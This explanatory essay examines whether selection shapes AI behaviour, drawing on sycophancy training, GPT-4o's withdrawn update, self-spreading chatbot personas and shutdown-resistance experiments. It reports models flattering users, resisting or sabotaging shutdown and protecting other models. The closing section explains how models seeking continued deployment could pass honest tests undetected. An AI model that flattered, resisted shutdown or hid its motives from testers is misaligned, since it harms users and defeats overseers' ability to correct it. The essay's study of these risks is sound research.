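When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before replying, the model usually justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its reply. But the training rewarded user approval within conversations of one or two exchanges, so it gave no advantage to a goal of persisting.

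No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues describe their advice setting as unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful replies. A more important limit for the question of fitness is that each round's model replaced the one before it. The harmful replies became common within a single lineage, and this would have happened even without a competing chatbot.

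### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Evidence from real users followed in April 2025, when ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, ran mainly on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces updates. OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on exemplary answers written by people or existing models. Then it has the model answer more prompts, rates the answers using a combination of reward signals, and trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. OpenAI gives candidates that do well in tests to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences and how much they use the new version.

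The April update added a reward signal based on those clicks. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided this was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

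OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. In both accounts OpenAI is explaining its own mistake, and neither includes measurements, so they cannot show how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

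Users' approval made flattering replies more likely during training. In the trial, users also liked the version that gave these replies, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. A few days later, the company selected against that version because of its flattery. Hendrycks could cite the episode because competition for approval produced the bad behaviour, and Boudry could cite it because the developer noticed the behaviour and rejected it. OpenAI rejected it quickly because the flattery was obvious. The behaviour that Williams and colleagues found in 2% of conversations would have been much harder to notice.

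### Removal, return and retirement

The restored version of GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app at the same time. The software developer Willison (2025) described many unhappy users in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would "watch usage" in deciding how long to offer older models. By 12 August all paying users had GPT-4o back by default, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

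Three days later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved. It would now say things like "Good question". The company distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but this figure understates its popularity among those who had the choice, since free users could not select it. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers preferred its conversational style and warmth and needed more time to move their work to other models. It also said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some business and education customers kept GPT-4o in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring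 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that some researchers, whom it does not name, saw the protests as a kind of self-preservation by the model. They argued that training had made GPT-4o warm and attentive, that people it comforted used it more, and that the heaviest users were more likely to campaign for it, so the model appeared to defend itself through them. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon considered the campaign a symptom of the problem, because the model was so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement.

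The argument is plausible, but nobody in the article measured how much of the campaign was due to the model's warmth. People also protested because the change disrupted their work, which happens when any company withdraws a familiar tool. If the warmth was the cause, it gained GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT. That is persistence, and it required no goal of persisting. (Some users' attachment was to a particular character they had developed in their chats, which is a different unit from the model.)

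### Responses, versions and products

It is easy to misread the history of GPT-4o because selection could have acted on three different units.

| What competes | What decides the outcome | What passes to later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Responses within a model | Approval and other reward signals in training | Nothing separate, since training alters one set of weights |
| Versions of a model | Tests, user trials and the developer's judgement | Weights, if the developer builds on the chosen version, or text it has written |
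| Products, such as rival chatbots | Customers, costs and the law | Designs, methods and data |

One of these units can succeed without helping the others. Flattering replies did well in training and in the trial, but the version that gave them lasted only a few days. A product can also outlast every model in it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users' existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026. Users' loyalty to ChatGPT does not by itself keep any particular set of weights in use.

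Versions are also less closely linked than their numbering suggests. OpenAI says each update of GPT-4o involved new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, applied to a base model. If the company starts from the same base each time, each version is a sibling of the next rather than its parent, so a flattering habit that one acquired in reinforcement learning would not pass to the next through its weights.

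It might still pass through text, because some of the exemplary answers come from existing models. OpenAI does not say which models these are or how many of the answers they write. The warmth of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 therefore has at least two possible explanations. They may have inherited some of GPT-4o's style, or OpenAI may have designed the warmth afresh because customers wanted it. In the second case, the likeness comes from a shared environment and is not evidence of heredity. One could look for evidence of heredity in quirks that nobody asked for. If GPT-4o often used some odd phrase and its successors did too, while unrelated chatbots did not, descent would be the better explanation.

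GPT-4o can also leave descendants when OpenAI's customers fine-tune it for their own purposes. These fine-tuned models run on OpenAI's computers, so they still depend on the company. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its remaining standard versions of GPT-4o for software developers on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule, although some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access for longer. A wolf's cubs can outlive it, and a fine-tuned model that people have downloaded from a site such as Hugging Face can likewise keep working after the parent model's maker withdraws the parent.

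### What a learned response still needs

For a response that users have taught a chatbot to become an evolutionary trait, three things have to be added:

1. The response must be part of something that people copy, such as a file of weights or a set of training examples. A habit that depends on one conversation, or on the notes a chatbot keeps about one user, goes no further.
2. There must be several variants that differ in the response.
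3. Descendants must resemble their parents in the response because of descent.

The response is also an adaptation only if it became common because it led people to make more descendants of the variants that had it. Leading people to keep one model in service for longer is not enough.

GPT-4o's flattery met the first condition because it was in the weights. For a few days it also met the second, because OpenAI had both a more flattering version and a less flattering one. OpenAI then went back to the less flattering version, and there is no public evidence that any later model descended from the more flattering one. The warmth that users campaigned for did affect later models, but it is unknown whether they inherited it or OpenAI designed it into them.

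A developer could meet all the conditions unintentionally. Suppose a developer keeps many versions of a chatbot in service and every month makes new ones by fine-tuning copies of the ones users return to most. If flattering versions each leave 20% more descendants per month than the others, and all those descendants are flattering too, they will grow from a tenth of all versions to about half in a year, because the ratio of flattering versions to others will rise by a factor of 1.2¹², or about 9. If a quarter of their descendants lose the flattery in fine-tuning, each flattering version leaves only 0.9 flattering descendants for every descendant another version leaves, and flattery becomes rarer.

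The developer might also train every new version on its users' approval. Flattery would then return each month even in versions that had not inherited it, and learning could explain how common it was without selection. To separate the two explanations, the developer could train some descendants of flattering and of plain-spoken versions without using approval. Any remaining difference in flattery between the two groups would have come from their parents.

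## Chatbot personas that spread through users

Some of the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were attached to a character, or persona, they had developed in their chats. A persona has a name, a way of talking and a set of professed beliefs. It depends partly on the model's weights and partly on the text the model is continuing, which includes instructions, earlier messages and saved notes. If the user, or someone they share that text with, pastes it into a new conversation, a similar persona may appear. No weights have been copied, so if anything has reproduced, it is the text or the persona.

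### What Lopez found on Reddit

The main evidence that personas spread comes from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had become delusional. She searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and found a much broader pattern. Users, most of them not psychotic, reported that their chatbot had "awakened" and began posting long statements it had written. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

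The personas shared many of the same themes, including spirals, recursion, their own awareness and the loss of continuity when a chat ends, and they often decorated their messages with alchemical symbols. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o.

Many of these users then helped to produce more personas. Lopez calls a short prompt for bringing out this general kind of persona a "seed", and a longer record for restoring a particular persona a "spore". Users posted seeds and spores, founded forums for them, and published manifestos, many of which were explicitly meant to enter the training data of later models. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. The activity declined from August 2025, around the time OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

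One person collected these cases from public posts, so they show that the pattern exists but say little about how common it is.

### What passes from one conversation to the next

A reader of Lopez's post explained how this could amount to reproduction. About a paragraph of a persona's writing is enough to make another chat continue in the same character, so a persona that encourages its user to post that writing online will tend to create more personas like itself.

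Raymond Douglas, a researcher who studies agency in AI systems, argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. He compares the pattern to a virus because it can do nothing without a model or a person to carry it. In Hull's terms, the text is the replicator and the persona is the interactor, because users' responses to the persona affect how many copies of the text they make.

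Suppose a persona starts calling its user "captain" halfway through a chat. Later conversations will inherit the habit only if somebody copies text that contains the word. If the user restores the persona from a record saved the week before, the habit is lost, much as a fault in one running copy of a model does not change the master file.

### One model in many separate conversations

Similar personas could also appear without any copying. Everyone who used GPT-4o was talking to largely the same weights. If training had made the model prone to this style, thousands of people could have asked it whether it was conscious and encountered similar personas without sharing any text with each other. The resemblance would then come from the shared model rather than from heredity.

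Several of Lopez's observations fit this explanation. The rise in April was sudden, whereas a text passed from user to user would more likely have spread slowly at first. Lopez suspects that OpenAI's update of 27 March caused the rise. She also thinks that the main themes arose independently in most cases, because some users were upset to find that other people had the insights they believed were their own.

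Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 sometimes drifted into a similar mystical state. One of Lopez's readers pointed out that Sonnet 4's training data probably included nothing written after January 2025, before the first reports of GPT-4o talking about spirals that April, so the Claude models had probably arrived at it separately. Other readers traced similar writing by language models back to 2022 and 2023. GPT-4o and the Claude models may both have learned from that older text, in which case their personas share an ancestor but neither descends from the other. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems identify themselves, suggests a more general reason for convergence, which is that there are probably many stable self-descriptions that a model tends to settle into.

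Copying clearly happens too, because people post seeds and some of them work. One reader reported using a single piece of text to restore the same persona on models from several companies. But *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) reports that pasting a conversation into a different model does not reliably bring back the same persona.

In the experiment, which tested a more elaborate method, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to favour an "awakened" persona from Reddit. Working with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this model then specified and wrote 50 conversations, which the researchers used to fine-tune an ordinary GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, the resulting model rated the persona's identity 1.38 points above the average of six alternatives, while ordinary GPT-4o rated it 1.08 points below.

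The parent also had to pick its own answer from pairs that each included one from another model. When the offspring had the persona's written instructions, the parent chose correctly in 29 of 50 cases, little better than guessing. When the offspring lacked them, the parent chose correctly in 49. When an ordinary GPT-4o had the instructions but no extra training, the parent mistook its answers for its own in 39 of 50 cases. The offspring had therefore inherited a preference through its weights, but most of what made the persona recognisable came from the instructions.

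### Following an arbitrary change

To tell whether similar personas descend from one another or arise separately from a common source, one can follow an arbitrary detail, such as an invented name or the harmless misprint in Hintze's experiment. Spirals don't help because we would expect them in either case.

Researchers could run such a test on closed copies of a model. They would take one persona's text and make two versions that differ only in the invented name of a lake. They would start 100 conversations with each version and 100 with no text. Each resulting persona would then write a text for a new conversation, and the researchers would repeat this for several rounds.

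Some features of a persona can come from the model while others are inherited from earlier conversations. Suppose that spirals appear in 60 of the 100 conversations that began without any text and in 70 of the 100 that began with the first version. Most of the spirals would then be due to the model. If the first lake's name appeared in 40 of the conversations descended from the first version and in none of the others, it would have been inherited.

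Old posts are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) studied Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The paper grouped posts from different agents if the posts shared a sequence of two to five words, and treated the earliest post in each group as the origin. Two agents running on the same model could easily produce the same two words independently. A shared rare misprint would be stronger evidence of copying, although both posts might have copied it from a third.

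Posts can also become more alike because similar agents gather in one place. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, analysed 42 of Moltbook's forums over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more similar in 12 forums and significantly less similar in eight. However, agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not generally grow more alike. Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined. On a measure where identical meaning scores 1, their first posts scored 0.47 against that forum's average post and 0.34 against another forum's. Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

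A forum can develop a common style even if no member picked it up from another. This may have happened in the forums Lopez found, if people whose chatbots already wrote about spirals went looking for one another.

### Memes and the reconstruction objection

Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that spreads from mind to mind as genes spread from body to body. Several of Lopez's readers applied the word to Spiral Personas, and one compared them to chain letters, which keep circulating because they include instructions to copy them.

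The standard objection to memes, pressed by the anthropologist Dan Sperber, is that people reconstruct ideas from fragmentary evidence, using what they already know and expect, rather than copying them. For example, someone set off by another person's laughter laughs in a way they already could, without copying the laugh they heard. If a seed works like this, it only triggers a persona the model was ready to produce, and the likeness between two such personas is evidence about the model.

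Chatbots make it possible to study copying and reconstruction separately. When a user pastes a seed into a chatbot, the text is copied exactly, but the model has to reconstruct the persona by generating it afresh. The objection that ideas are reconstructed rather than copied therefore applies only to the persona. Even there, it does not rule out heredity, which does not require faithful copying.

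An experiment with AI agents shows how much the method of transmission matters. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set up chains of agents that exchanged messages in pairs. After each conversation, the agents lost their memory of it and kept only their files. The first agent's files held a text that promoted a belief and encouraged the agent to pass it on. The researchers made these texts by repeatedly having a language model alter candidates and keeping those that spread best with their message intact.

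When agents retold the message in their own words, its meaning often changed. A text about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that recognise one another. Another changed from praise of American technology to a description of the type of computer the agents were running on. In one chain that lost its original message, the texts kept spreading about as well as before. Other texts included instructions to copy at least part of their wording exactly, and these kept their content over many more meetings.

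In the Price equation, retelling adds a large transmission term because it pulls each message towards what the models most readily accept. If chains that start from different messages all end at the same one, the initial differences have not been inherited, even if the last few agents seem to repeat one another faithfully. Exact copying keeps this term small, so selection can build on differences between texts. Papadopoulos and colleagues report some evidence of such adaptation in longer runs.

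Many of the successful texts also shared a style, with talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance, largely regardless of the belief they promoted. Lopez's personas have a similar style. Such language may help a text to spread, but a language model wrote the alterations and may have tended to write that way, so the similarity could again come from a common source.

Harmful versions of these texts spread less well than benign ones, some models resisted the texts completely, and a short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost total protection. On Moltbook itself, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such texts but none that was very successful.

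### Whose fitness is at stake

A manifesto that 10,000 people read but nobody reuses has no offspring. In the agent experiment, a text's expected number of offspring is roughly the chance of transmission per meeting times the number of meetings. For texts that told agents to carry out an action on their computers, that chance was 55% if the agent had stored the text in a file loaded automatically at the start of each session, and 17% if it had stored the text elsewhere. Over three meetings, an agent would infect 1.65 others on average in the first case, so the text would spread, and 0.51 in the second, so it would die out.

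A persona's fitness is harder to define because it is unclear when two conversations contain the same persona. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents on Moltbook, found that agents matched their declared personas only weakly, and even less as they interacted more. If a persona changes this much within one agent's history, researchers must decide which features identify it before they can count its descendants.

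The model's fitness is also a separate matter, because pasting a text into ChatGPT at most helps keep the model in service. Lopez found that personas often moved to other companies' models, frequently at the chatbot's suggestion. This could help the text survive but reduce the fitness of the model that wrote it, by taking users away.

One reader of *Persona Parasitology* doubted that texts were under much selection. The reader argued that training rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual writing because some users loved it, and that the persona was a learned response in the model's weights. In support, the reader noted that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. This would happen if the model were the source, but a text that spread by copying would also decline if it lost the only host in which it worked well, as a parasite in Tierra does without hosts.

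Douglas predicted that if selection on the texts is strong, they should have split by about late 2026 into varieties suited to different ways of spreading, such as private relationships, public posting and training data. If they still looked alike by then, that would be evidence against strong selection, though he added that a small population might have had too few generations for the differences to show.

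Personas that lament the end of each chat may move users to save and share the personas' words, so selection could favour laments whether or not they express real feelings. Lopez is increasingly convinced that it makes sense to say personas try to spread. Even a persona with that goal would leave no descendants if nobody copied its text.

### Whether "parasite" is the right word

A biological parasite lives off its host and harms it, and biologists measure that harm by the effect on the host's survival and reproduction. Lopez uses the word "parasite" only for personas that spread themselves and also harm their users. She thinks most of the cases qualify, mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs, but the effects she describes range from preventing suicide to causing it.

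A reader objected that the claim about most cases lacked support. Lopez gave no measurements of harm and had no comparison group. Her method would also miss people who talked to a persona privately and came to no harm, and people who became too ill to post. A study to establish harm would need to follow people with personas over time and compare their health, work and relationships with those of similar people who used chatbots just as much but had no persona.

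Other readers objected that the users had chosen to help and might be misguided altruists. Lopez replied that neither consent nor good intentions would rule out parasitism, since an infected ant might also feel that it was acting freely. She is right that a host can be willing, but willingness isn't evidence of harm either. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI*, a later reply, would extend the term "parasite" to any AI system that uses people merely as means to a machine's goals. Under that definition, a text that made its users happier could still count as a parasite, and we could no longer tell from the word whether anyone was worse off.

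The harm a text does may also depend on how it spreads. In the study of disease, a parasite that needs its host to stay active for a long time does better if it does little damage. Douglas applies this principle to personas, expecting those in long private relationships to be fairly mild and those that spread through training data to be potentially much more harmful, since a user has to upload the text only once. Testing this prediction also requires measuring harm. Until someone does, the texts could equally be harmless or, for some users, beneficial.

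## Models that act to avoid being shut down or replaced

In tests, some language models have interfered after researchers told them they were about to be switched off, which goes further than a persona lamenting the end of a chat. Evolution is one possible explanation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that survival is the first thing practically any entity learns. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports on an article in which the psychologist Peter J. Marshall disagrees. He points out that natural selection is a historical process that makes some features more common over generations. It probably favoured rabbits that run from foxes, but it gives no individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive.

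Fitness and a persistence goal can exist without each other. A bacterium has fitness but no goals. A model with the goal of staying in service could achieve it and still have a fitness of zero if nobody could copy or fine-tune it. A persistence goal can also lower fitness. If developers test their candidate models and build only on those that accept shutdown, the models that openly resist will leave no descendants.

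### Three sources of self-preserving behaviour

An AI system may try to preserve itself as a means to another goal, as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, improve the chances of achieving a final goal across a wide range of goals and situations.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's formal version of the problem. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely to be pressed, or make it more likely to be pressed. Suppose finishing its task is worth 1 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected value is 0.5. If interfering cuts that chance to 10%, the expected value rises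 to 0.9, so the agent will interfere. An agent that preferred being shut down would make a press more likely.

The result assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If the agent counted tampering itself as a loss of 0.5, interfering would be worth only 0.4, and it would leave the button alone. Thorstad also objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying in operation may help with one goal but hinder the others.

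Many goals fit the same rewards, so training doesn't determine which one a model has. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training. It proves that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it must choose between shutting down and avoiding shutdown.

A model may also act to avoid shutdown because it imitates characters like those in its training text. Language models first learn to predict text, which requires them to produce realistic human dialogue and stories. According to the theory in Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, the assistant that users talk to is one of the many characters a model can simulate. People in the training text usually want to go on living, and so do many fictional robots, so a model may talk or act as such a character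 would.

Models can learn this behaviour from text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on answers defending an AI system's continued operation, for example by saying that a shutdown would lose unfinished work. When the researchers tested the models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, the models argued for their own preservation. In one conversation that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model clearly argued its case but neither refused nor deceived anyone. The researchers chose the training text to teach this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how much self-preservation models pick up from ordinary training data.

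The third source is selection. Self-preservation would be an adaptation if it caused models to leave more descendants, as might happen among programs that copied themselves. There is no evidence of this for the models that companies release. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. The training changed what the models learned, but, as with flattery, that is not yet a difference in how many descendants people made from them.

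### The maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown experiment and first reported it in 2025. According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

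When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell sharply in o3 and GPT-5, to 2% and 0%, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the message also told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The difference may come from where the instructions were placed. Thorstad's figures come from tests in which Palisade put them in the user's message, but Palisade also ran tests with them in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

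### Whether ambiguous instructions explain the results

In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models might not have known which instruction to follow. The user had asked them to finish the maths problems, and the shutdown would prevent that. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test, which they ran 1,000 times in each condition with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

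| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The first figure overstates the problem because the researchers counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, while Palisade counted only successful resistance. In the last three conditions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs.

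The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model with such a drive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, and should still have resisted after finishing its task. However, seeing no refusals in 1,000 runs does not rule out rare refusals. A model that refused in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without refusing.

Another possible explanation is that Gemini took the shutdown message for part of the puzzle. Its written reasoning included this possibility in a third of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures that followed an advance instruction. One of the researchers compared the model's situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the real challenge is to get around this.

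A reader replied that a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have reasons to avoid shutdown. It may recognise that staying on would help with its task but give the instruction more weight. The researchers accepted that the models sometimes reasoned this way about the task at hand, but saw no evidence of a general aim of self-preservation that persisted across situations. The reader thought this distinction mattered less, because a model that worked out in every new task that staying on was useful would be dangerous even without a lasting goal. Both interpretations trace the behaviour to the assigned task, so neither depends on selection for survival.

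Palisade's researchers suggested that ambiguous instructions and survival behaviour might explain the resistance but noted, according to Live Science, that these "can't be the whole explanation". Their own clearer instructions had not eliminated it. When Google DeepMind tried those instructions in its version of the test, they worked less well than DeepMind's own. The results evidently depend heavily on the exact wording, so the maths test is a poor way to detect a weak preference for survival.

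Some evidence fits the ambiguity explanation less easily. According to the forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, models in Anthropic's tests, which used fictional scenarios, sometimes took seriously harmful action even when they had no competing task to finish and the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them. The models may have had a goal of persisting, or they may have been imitating how a threatened character behaves in a story.

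### Results from 2026

In October 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI ran a similar maths test on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* reports that the model prevented its shutdown in 39% of runs when it was only warned, and in 2.56% when it was clearly told to allow it. The newer model therefore showed the same pattern as in 2025, with a clear instruction preventing most of this behaviour but not all of it.

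*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test, using ordinary programming work. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of tasks in progress and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the second set. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

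Without the signature check, Qwen's rate of apparent resistance on the second set rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23.0%. Part of this may be caution about a request that anyone could have forged. Such caution can also protect a model from unauthorised shutdown requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

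Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, so doubt about who sent the request cannot explain every failure to comply. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. Models commonly wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told that it had almost used up its budget and must stop, it decided to apply its fix before the budget ran out. The stated reasons may not be the real ones. The test covered only goals that a user had supplied, so it could not detect a goal that a model had acquired in training.

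In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the circumstances to find out what causes such behaviour. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as avoiding a shutdown or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases.

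When the approved procedure could not succeed, use of the shortcut rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was no longer useful. Wording that made the model's existence seem at stake changed the rate by only half a point, and in the other direction. These models were responding to whether the shortcut would help complete the task. A persistence goal should have made them more sensitive to the threat to their existence, though only some of the seven tasks included such a threat.

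Models sometimes also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash prevented another model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials in which the two had worked together well. A Google DeepMind team had found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals. Dawn Song, who led the university experiments, said her prompts contained no such language.

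A goal of self-preservation does not explain why a model would protect another model. Biologists explain some self-sacrifice by its benefits to relatives. For that explanation to apply to models, earlier models that protected their relatives must have left more descendants, and nobody has shown that they did. A simpler explanation is that models imitate human loyalty, which is consistent with the effect of a good working relationship on this behavior.

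### Thought patterns that get themselves selected

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed a more general way to connect motives with selection. His behavioural selection model, first published in 2025, concerns cognitive patterns, the recurring ways a network arrives at its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded behaviour, and developers then decide which models to deploy. In a later restatement, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen asks which patterns cause the actions in training that would do most to give those patterns influence in deployment.

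Three kinds of pattern could do equally well:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to it, such as a high reward.
- **Schemers** want something else in the long run, such as power, and seek selection as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are collections of habits that happen to score well, such as flattering the user, without any overall aim.

All three might behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. A model that flatters only out of habit will keep flattering, but a schemer may stop as soon as it has a better way to gain power. Mallen notes that human motives vary similarly. Some people want children and others want status. Evolution favoured both desires in the past, but they lead to different lives today.

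"Fitness" here means influence on how the deployed model behaves, rather than expected offspring. A cognitive pattern can gain this influence within a single network, without being copied. The two meanings become more similar when developers choose among several models and build new ones from the winners. Unlike fitness-seekers, organisms are shaped by selection without trying to be selected. A sheepdog that herds well may have many puppies, for example, but it doesn't herd in order to be bred.

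Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen published in January 2026, distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. A reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task. A narrower version cares only about the rewards that follow from its current action, although the two act alike if the only reward comes at the end of the task. An influence-seeker wants to be the model that does the work in deployment, and will give up reward for that. Only the influence-seeker has something like a goal of persisting, since a pure reward-seeker would accept being withdrawn after its task in return for a perfect score.

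Mallen argues that such motives could arise because they are simple. One goal that applies everywhere may be easier to learn than a long list of habits. A schemer has to work out that being selected serves its real aim, but this extra reasoning makes no difference to its behaviour in training. The reasoning might therefore fade, leaving a model that wants selection for its own sake.

Mallen calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. The argument is also open to doubt because a model that aims to score well must still learn how to do so on every kind of task, so it may have almost as much to learn as a model that simply acquires the habits. Mallen also says that his theoretical model omits the effects of an AI system's own reflection, which might matter most, and of culture that AI systems may come to share. In a later essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*,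 he nevertheless argues that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

Any of the motives discussed so far could explain why a model refuses to shut down during a task, so researchers need situations in which those motives lead to different choices. One is a shutdown after the task is complete, as in Google DeepMind's last condition. Another is a replacement that would do the same task better. In both situations, a model whose only goal is the task has no reason to object, but a model whose goal is to stay in use does.

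*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model had to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another. In some versions the model was the software already in use, and in others it was the proposed replacement. The researchers inferred a bias towards itself if the model called the costs of switching serious in the first role and trivial in the second. General caution about upgrades can't explain that difference, because it should be the same in both roles. But the model could be imitating people, who argue in the same way when they defend their own jobs.

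Redwood Research suggests using "honest tests" to detect reward-seekers. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated system, and the model may understand that misusing this control will lead them to withdraw the model. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should take the reward anyway. An influence-seeker should refuse because it wants to be deployed, and a model that seeks neither reward nor influence should also refuse. Developers therefore cannot use good behaviour in the test to distinguish an influence-seeker from the model they want.

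Rejecting the models that fail could therefore make the remaining problem harder to see. Suppose that, of 100 candidate models, 60 are well behaved, 30 are reward-seekers and 10 are influence-seekers. A test that catches 27 of the reward-seekers and none of the influence-seekers leaves 73 models. The influence-seekers' share of the misbehaving models rises from a quarter to more than three quarters. If developers build the next generation from those 73, and the descendants inherit these motives, the influence-seekers' concealment has raised their fitness. Anders's *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* assigns a moderately high likelihood to the related possibility that repeated rounds of development will favour models that protect their goals from being changed.

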